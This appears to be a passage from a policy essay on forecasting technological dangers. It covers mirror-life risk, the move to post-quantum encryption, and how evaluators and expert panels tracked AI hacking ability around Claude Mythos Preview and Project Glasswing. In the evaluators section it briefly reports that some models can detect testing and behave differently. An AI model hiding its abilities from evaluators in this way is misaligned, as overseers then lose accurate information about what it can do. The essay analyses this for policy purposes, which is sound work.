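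The same calculation gives a less certain answer for mirror ribosomes. Suppose they would also save $10 billion, and that permitting them has a 1% chance of leading to a mirror organism. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000, and a ban is worthwhile only if the damage would exceed $100 trillion, or roughly a year of the world's economic output. Someone who expects mirror bacteria to destroy most complex life will still support the ban, while someone who expects a bad pandemic will not. The case for banning mirror ribosomes therefore depends partly on how bad the worst case is, which no experiment can fully answer without creating a mirror organism.

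### Money, membership and publicity

The same funders support much of this debate. Open Philanthropy paid for Esvelt's early research and, under its new name, is one of several funders of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund requested and sponsored the National Academies workshop, helped to pay for the other Washington workshop, supports the Carnegie group, and organised the session recorded in AAI's *Mirror-image biomolecules* (2026). A government that counted all these events as separate expert opinions would overestimate support for the warning.

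The fund does not seem to have controlled what people said. The National Academies published the doubts of Thompson, Chakraborty and others, and the October poll found more opponents than supporters of a ban. Bodies with no link to the fund, including UNESCO's committee, also took the danger seriously, and RAND paid for its own guide. Several of the scientists who issued the warning gave up research they had hoped to do. The funding probably influenced how much attention the subject received more than it influenced what each meeting concluded. Paying committed sceptics to run the immune tests would be a good way to address the remaining suspicion.

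Wealthy countries hosted most of the meetings and supplied many of the people involved. According to the National Academies, the *Science* article has authors from ten countries. WHO names nine, of which only Brazil, China and India are not rich, and none is in Africa. The main 2025 meetings took place in Paris, Manchester and Washington. Astrobiology's *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists an event in Singapore among the plans for 2025, but it was moved to autumn 2026. The reliance on wealthy countries is a serious weakness because, as WHO notes, mirror bacteria could do disproportionate harm in low- and middle-income countries, where new drugs would probably also arrive last.

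The organisers can reply that they had to start with the countries whose laboratories might build a mirror cell, and that they made some effort to reach others. They briefed the United Nations and Brazilian research funders before publication, and two of the Carnegie group's co-chairs are a former South African member of parliament and the head of a Chinese research institute. Expertise is also scarce everywhere. In *James Smith on why he quit everything to work on a biothreat*, Smith says that in many countries a newcomer could become the national expert on mirror-life policy within weeks or months. These replies explain the imbalance, but a global ban would still need the consent of governments that had little part in designing it.

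Publicizing the danger creates an information hazard, since a warning that an organism could kill almost everything might interest someone who wants to do that. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay, argues that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it. This argument is persuasive for now. The basic idea had been in print since 1992, and public funders were openly paying for work towards mirror cells in 2019. The scientists doing that work did not know the danger, so secrecy would have left them working towards a mirror cell. A would-be attacker gains little from hearing about an organism that the best laboratories cannot make.

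That balance will change as the technology improves, because fewer scientists will need the warning and more people will be able to misuse it. The case for publicizing the general danger therefore does not extend to every technical detail of building the organism. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to prepare for objections and misunderstandings before speaking about the subject. Governments would also do well to decide in advance which results they want scientists to discuss privately first.

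## Quantum computers and encryption

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects the internet, just as nobody has built a mirror bacterium. People described both dangers long before anyone could create them, but engineers can replace encryption and cannot replace an immune system. The American mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how such a computer would break codes. The US government published replacements in August 2024 and will require them in new equipment for national security systems from 1 January 2027. These preparations assumed that the attack would come from a quantum computer, but in November 2026 AI agents weakened an older form of encryption without one.

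### What Shor's algorithm would do

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Each user has a public key, which others use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who found the primes could work out the private key. Multiplying them is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them when they have hundreds of digits. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which depend on a different calculation that is also easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA and elliptic curves also provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software.

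Shor's algorithm would solve both problems. To factor a number N, it uses a smaller number a and the remainders left after dividing a, a², a³ and so on by N. The remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle, r, can be used to find the factors. If N is 15 and a is 2, the remainders repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 1, so r is 4. Raising a to the power r/2 then gives 2² = 4, and the numbers one below and one above it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the factors are the largest divisors that N shares with each of these two neighbours. Some choices of a fail, and the user then tries another.

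An ordinary computer can find the cycle for 15, but a typical RSA number has 617 digits and a cycle far too long to search. A quantum computer could process many powers of *a* at once, in a combined state called a superposition, and use interference between them to find the length of the cycle. Longer keys would not help much, so the defence had to come from different mathematics. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes it more than a billion times harder for an ordinary computer to break, but only about eight times harder for a quantum one.

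Computers usually use public-key encryption only to agree on a temporary key, then encrypt the conversation with a faster cipher that quantum computers threaten much less. But an eavesdropper who records the whole exchange today could use a quantum computer years later to recover the temporary key and read everything. Switching to new encryption after the exchange would not protect that recording. President Trump's order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), gives this as a reason to act before such a computer exists. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because attackers cannot forge them this way until they have a quantum computer.

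### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Let x be how many years the data must stay secret, y how many years it will take to replace the encryption, and z how many years remain until somebody has a quantum computer able to break that encryption. The data is at risk if x + y > z.

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing the encryption takes 8 years (y), and the machine arrives in 12 years (z). Since x + y is 18, which is more than 12, there is a problem, even though the replacement will be finished four years before the machine arrives. Data encrypted today are safe because they need to stay secret only until year 10. But data encrypted after year 2 must stay secret past year 12, so an eavesdropper could read anything encrypted between year 2 and the replacement in year 8 while it still mattered. For example,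 a file encrypted in year 7 should stay secret until year 17 but becomes readable in year 12.

In general, the period of exposure runs from year z − x to year y. If better engineering brought the machine forward to year 8, the period would begin in year −2, or two years ago. It would include messages that people have already sent, which no later rule could protect. The owner of the data can often change only y, because z is out of their control and x may be fixed by the data itself. A medical record, for example, must stay private for as long as the patient cares about it. To avoid any exposure in the original example, the owner would have to finish the replacement in two years instead of eight.

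The inequality gives a date for "too late", which Collingridge never did, and that date can fall long before anyone demonstrates the capability. It is still a rough guide, mainly because nobody knows z. It also treats the replacement as a single event, though a sensible organisation would move its most sensitive data first, and it assumes that an eavesdropper is recording everything.

### An open contest

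In December 2016, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's civilian encryption standards, publicly asked for replacements for encryption methods that a quantum computer could break. It received 82 proposals by the deadline a year later, accepted 69 as complete, and published them, inviting anyone to attack them. Researchers broke several within weeks. NIST eliminated candidates over successive rounds and announced its first four choices in July 2022.

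Some schemes failed very late.

| Scheme | How far it had got | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, for signatures | Finalist in the third round | In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, showed how to recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop |
| SIKE, for agreeing keys | Fourth round, as a possible extra standard | In summer 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core |
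| HAWK, for signatures | Third round of a later contest for more signature schemes | In July 2026 an Anthropic researcher working with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview halved its effective key size |

SIKE's underlying idea had survived for more than ten years, and the attack used a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew. The HAWK result, which Anthropic published with working code, is less severe than the other two but still serious. Each extra bit in a key doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits removes far more than half the protection. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post, reports that the company published the HAWK result alongside an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data.

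On 13 August 2024 NIST published three standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

Openness suited this problem because nobody can prove that an encryption scheme is secure. The best evidence is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and an unknown researcher can make a reputation by breaking a famous one. A successful attack is also easy to confirm. According to Scientific American, a researcher named Lu recently factored RSA-260, a 260-digit public challenge number. Anyone can check the result by dividing the number by Lu's 130-digit prime. The contest's judges could rely on demonstrations like this, whereas a horizon-scanning panel has to combine opinions that may range from 1 to 99.

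Publishing an attack on a draft scheme also creates little information hazard, because hardly anyone is using the scheme yet. The Novichok formulas were more hazardous to publish, because potential victims could not protect themselves by switching to something else, as users of a broken scheme can. Another reason for NIST to work in public was that foreign governments and companies would have to trust the result. In 2006 it had approved a random number generator promoted by the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency. It withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a back door.

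But a public contest tests algorithms only against the attacks that people think to try. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which both survived the contest, depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where finding the point nearest to a given position is very hard. Both standards use lattices with an extra repeating structure, which saves space but gives attackers a pattern they could try to exploit.

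In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum method for exploiting that pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier, finds that the method is nowhere near practical. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The method matters because it means that enlarging the structured parts of the lattice would add less security than expected. CIRG expects improvements but does not know whether they will ever reduce the computation needed for a real attack. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort.

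NIST had partly prepared for this. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, and in March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which depends on error-correcting codes, as a second way to agree on keys. The cryptographers want more variety, even if some of the algorithms are slower.

### How large a machine, and how soon

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that many physical qubits are needed to form one reliable qubit. Published estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key have fallen a thousandfold since 2012.

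| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | About 1 billion | About a day |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, which accompanied the 2025 estimate, presents such figures as a reason to keep working on the new encryption. The estimates fell mostly because researchers improved the algorithm and error correction, not because they assumed better hardware. A forum that tracked only hardware would have missed most of the drop.

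The estimates fell again in 2026. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that results from Google and the start-up Oratomic could bring forward the threat to RSA and elliptic curves. Google's team estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common elliptic-curve key in minutes. Oratomic's team put the minimum at about 10,000 qubits made from single atoms, though the attack would take much longer. Today's machines are still too small and too prone to error for either attack.

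Some cryptographers think the threat is exaggerated. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched the existing records for quantum factoring with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. Their criticism of the public demonstrations is fair, since these have factored only tiny numbers or numbers chosen to be easy. It is weaker as a forecast, because Shor's algorithm needs long calculations with almost no errors. The record could therefore stay low until error correction works at scale, then rise very quickly. The number of reliable qubits that a laboratory can run together would be a better threshold than the largest number factored.

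The Global Risk Institute in Toronto runs the best-known survey of when quantum computers might break encryption. Every year since 2019, it has asked quantum specialists how likely it is that a machine able to break 2,048-bit RSA in 24 hours will exist within various periods. The average answer for the next ten years was 19% to 34% in 2024 and 28% to 49% in 2025. For the next 15 years, the 2025 average was 51% to 70%. Each result is a range because the experts choose from broad bands, such as 5% to 30%, and the organisers average the bottoms and tops separately. The range therefore does not measure how much the experts disagree, and averaging has the drawbacks already described for panels.

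Mosca co-wrote the survey and co-founded evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. That is a reason to look at the figures carefully, though the respondents are independent specialists. They may be too hopeful about their own field, but they also know its obstacles better than outsiders do.

### Deadlines and progress

The American deadlines come from several bodies. The June order sets a 2030 deadline for federal agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems, allows another year for digital signatures, and excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the order more broadly, as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. *New executive orders and government strategy* (2026), by the American law firm Skadden, adds the dates for the Department of War.

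| Date | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for national security systems | Choose quantum-resistant products for new purchases |
| 31 December 2030 | Civilian agencies, for their most sensitive systems | Agree keys with the new methods |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal contractors, once regulators finish a rule | Comply with NIST's standards |
| 31 December 2030 | Department of War | Make every system able to use the new methods, or retire it |
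| 31 December 2031 | Civilian agencies, for the same systems | Sign with the new methods |
| 31 December 2031 | Department of War | Use the new methods in every system |
| End of 2035 | Users of NIST's standards | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves |

The last date comes from NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). In an intermediate stage, NIST will "deprecate" the old methods, meaning that people may still use them but must accept the risk. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that this will apply to every approved key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the timetable on 27 October, and NIST (2026) said the same day that companies could use the plan for their own preparations. Within six weeks, NIST was preparing to replace the timetable with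 a faster one.

The warning date for this case is 1994. The rule date is 1 January 2027, when the purchasing rule starts, although a government memorandum had required agencies to list their vulnerable systems in November 2022. There is no capability date yet. The United States has therefore written a binding rule before a quantum computer can break a real key, but it took 32 years and may still be too late. An agency might encrypt a file in the old way on the last day of 2030 and need it to stay secret for ten years. The file is safe only if nobody builds a capable machine before the end of 2040. According to the 2025 survey, somebody probably will build one by then, so the agency could meet its deadline and still lose the secret.

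Systems have adopted post-quantum key agreement much faster than post-quantum signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and SSH, a tool for controlling remote computers. By October 2025, more than half of the human traffic through Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, used post-quantum key agreement. Few systems have changed their signatures, and it is reasonable to upgrade key agreement first because traffic recorded now could be decrypted later. But signatures may take longer to replace, because some devices check software updates with a fixed key that can't be changed remotely.

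### Attacks without a quantum computer

In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, explains that one makes it easier to forge signatures and the other makes it easier to factor keys. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, writes that one forgery takes four billion requests and that DeepMind cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5. Neither attack threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more. NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit keys for signatures at the end of 2013, so the attacks mostly threaten old equipment that nobody has updated.

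The practical damage is small, but the result exposes a gap in the planning. Agencies had measured z as the time until a quantum computer arrives. An eavesdropper with a recording can use any attack that works, so z should be the time until the first practical attack of any kind, which a survey of quantum specialists cannot estimate.

More serious news followed within a month, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted faster upgrades. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses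 while testing unreleased models. These are flaws in the mathematics, unlike the software bugs that AI also finds. They do not affect NIST's new standards and are separate from the lattice results.

Neither the government nor the companies have named the broken methods or said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for impractical attacks. If a practical attack does exist, the capability will have arrived before the purchasing rule, and by a route its drafters did not have in mind.

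The preparation would still help. The new standards use different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, so anyone who has fully switched is protected against both Shor's algorithm and these weaknesses. Countries that had waited for better evidence about quantum computers would only now be starting the kind of contest that took NIST eight years.

Soghoian objects to the secrecy because administrators do not know which systems to fix first, and because panicked upgrades cost more than planned ones and can take important services offline. On 3 December, NIST (2026) promised an earlier timetable but named no algorithm. The companies reply that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers.

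Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because billions of devices use the old encryption and nobody can replace it in a week. In NIST's contest, by contrast, the schemes under attack protected almost nothing. The case for withholding the names is weaker, because the response is already revealing them. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. An attacker can infer from that date that P-256 is probably affected, while a hospital administrator who doesn't follow browser announcements may miss it.

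Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Google had already chosen 2029.

A fast move to the new standards carries a risk, since AI systems are also looking for weaknesses in lattices. One protection is a hybrid, which combines an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. Chrome and Mozilla recommend one that pairs an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. As Otto describes it, the NSA's advisory gives as much weight to how easily an owner can replace an algorithm as to the algorithm's strength. In Mosca's terms, easier replacement reduces y for every future change of algorithm, including a change from ML-KEM if somebody breaks it.

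## Evaluators and expert panels for artificial intelligence

AI had become much better at attacking ordinary software several months before it weakened RSA. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used programs and write the code to exploit them. Governments, companies and expert panels had been tracking AI's hacking ability for years and expected it to improve, but they underestimated how fast. When the flaws started to arrive, many of the people who had to fix them could not keep up.

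### What the forums had said

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular summary of research on AI's abilities and risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* says that the 2025 edition discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real attacks.

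The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published two months before Mythos, reported strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI. In one case, attackers had automated 80–90% of an intrusion and stepped in only for critical decisions. In a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, an AI system had found 77% of the flaws that the organisers planted in real software. But Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet carry out a whole attack, because it ran irrelevant commands, lost track of its progress and failed to recover from simple errors. They also thought it lacked the numerical precision to break encryption. Within two months a model had completed a simulated attack from start to finish, and by November Google DeepMind's agents had found weaknesses in RSA encryption.

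Bengio and colleagues warned that tests could understate the danger. Outsiders had reportedly connected some models to better tools and got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found. Some models could also detect that they were being tested and behave differently.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that has tested models since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that a model completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025, and that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

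The AI Security Institute soon shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* discloses that the institute made the new estimate internally in February 2026. The change raises the expected growth in task length over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. This was a much more urgent warning, but the institute appears to have published it only after Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

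Companies had also provided some evidence. The 80–90% figure came from an AI developer's account of how attackers had used its models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump in hacking ability. The surprise was therefore the timing of Mythos, as it had been with the Soviet bomb. If the institute's December report counts as the warning, the public had about four months' notice.

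### What Anthropic disclosed

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody misuse a program, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from a Washington think tank, recounts that Mythos found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and chained several together in a single attack. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives examples:

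- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything;
- reliable exploits for publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

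Outsiders could check little of this at first, since publishing a full list of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the security company VulnCheck, employee Patrick Garrity recalls wondering whether the launch was an overhyped marketing campaign.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided an independent check. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested whether it could attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. It completed an average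 of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate is useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert somebody. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for triggering alerts. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to.

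### How big was the jump?

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats exploiting known flaws and finding new ones as separate skills and reaches different conclusions about each.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A defender who had relied on the trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026.

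Many people doubted the jump because GPT-5.5 seemed as good as Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute found the two models similar, and that GPT-5.5 also finished the simulated company attack. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch's own index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend.

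The two versions also complicated the institute's work. In the first evaluation, Mythos failed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI, the stronger version, which Anthropic gave its partners, later completed it in three of ten attempts. An evaluator can report only on the version a company provides, and a newer one may already be in use.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had also begun to search much harder, helped by up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. If they had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE says some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising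 a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

A better test came from curl, a data transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage in this area may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. In terms of the Pentagon's five-step process, Mythos may have improved the later screens more than the first scan. Improving the later screens matters because maintainers spend much of their time checking false alarms.

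### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing the model publicly. The aim was for them to repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 partners had access at first and had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, when Anthropic expanded the project.

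Partners with large staffs could use it quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to the United Nations panel. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that new models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Early users still had to direct the models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

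Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that others depend on. Anthropic searches this code itself and records the results in a public ledger, which VulnCheck has followed.

| Anthropic's open-source ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
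| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

In eight weeks the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, which Garrity calls a staggering failure. The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on what one counts. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, but maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers had received another 4,866, which would put the share fixed at about 4%. That is still very low, but much of the delay occurs before maintainers receive a report, because people at Anthropic could not check the findings as fast as the model produced them.

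The ledger also misses some repairs. Garrity has traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The ledger therefore reveals little about Glasswing as a whole, but it is good evidence of a backlog where maintainers have the fewest resources.

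In October Anthropic changed its approach. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that sends reports and proposed fixes straight to maintainers who sign up. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers.

The scanner's results differed greatly between two projects. By early November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports in one email and found no false alarms among them. The same scanner can produce both results because experts had already searched curl thoroughly, so few real flaws remained and false alarms made up more of the total.

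Radare2 has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. Its policy is to fix and disclose any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

### Did early warning help the defenders?

For well-staffed organisations, it probably did. Mozilla began using AI to look for flaws in February 2026, two months before the announcement, and eventually had over 100 developers on the work. On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, it released a version of Firefox with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla benefited much more from early access to the model than from any general warning, because programmers cannot work out from rising test scores which lines of code to change.

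The general warnings seem to have helped small projects less. By December 2025, anyone could read that AI's hacking skills were improving quickly, and it was reasonable to expect many more bug reports. Somebody could have started paying more people to handle them, but the state of the ledger almost a year later suggests that too few did.

Mosca's inequality, which compares the time needed to replace encryption with the time until somebody can break it, also applies here. A maintainer who fixes about five flaws a day needs 75 days to fix 372. If attackers will have a similar model in 30 days, more than half of the flaws will still be open then. Glasswing gave defenders a short head start. GPT-5.5 was on general sale about three weeks after the launch, though it was weaker at exploitation and its maker could still block misuse. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make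 the Mythos Debate Moot* that models anyone can download were improving so fast that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. That month the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to action. Uren reads it as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from people who would misuse them.

Even a few weeks can be valuable when the flaw is in an operating system or browser, because these update themselves on millions of machines. The benefit is hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a month after the launch that many security specialists thought the public reaction was overblown. Garrity makes a similar point, noting that attackers have exploited only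 two of the 442 vulnerabilities. But this does not settle the argument, because the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

### Access, independence and the right to publish

An evaluator needs to see the right model, be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, and be able to tell people about it. No existing forum meets all three conditions.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, almost the same access as its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

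The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report appeared in July 2026.

| Forum | What it can see | Who controls it | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies provide | The British government | Its own test results |
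| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what employees see | An outside nonprofit, admitted by the company | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto but can require narrow redactions in |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Outside organisations, admitted by the company | Their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Independent writers, with comments from governments and companies | Whatever the writers decide, except policy recommendations |
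| UN panel | Mostly published research | Its members | Scientific findings, but no policy prescriptions and nothing on military AI |

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of giving early warning, because they can follow a model while the company is still developing it. If METR had been inside Anthropic in early 2026, it might have seen the early and later versions of Mythos and noticed how much had changed. Access also helps evaluators assess models that recognise when they are being tested. According to the United Nations panel, researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can do this with a private model only if the company gives them deeper access.

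METR is less independent than a bank examiner. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose a different one, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. METR's right to publish without a veto is a real protection, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. A government institute is less dependent on any one company, though it may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass its own government or help an attacker.

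The expert panels are better at explaining a danger than at spotting it first. The UN panel's account of Mythos came three months after the launch and relies largely on what Anthropic and its partners had published. The panel's mandate prevents it from considering military uses, although armed forces and intelligence services are among the most capable hackers. The panel can issue short briefs between its annual reports, which would help it react faster. It is most useful to the many governments that have no experts of their own. The panel notes that even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the field.

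The two panels are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel's report also cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", which is essentially Collingridge's dilemma.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, brings outside checks to more companies. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose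 their auditors before it is settled what the audits must cover.

The accord is voluntary, so it does not provide a rule date. California has required large developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, three months before Mythos. That rule is binding, but it left Anthropic to decide alone who could use the model.

### Predicting or preparing

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the way governments use such forums. In this approach, which the paper calls "predict-then-act", officials rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, so they worked badly against COVID-19. AI is even harder to predict, and some forecasters were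 years out on its virology skill. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year.

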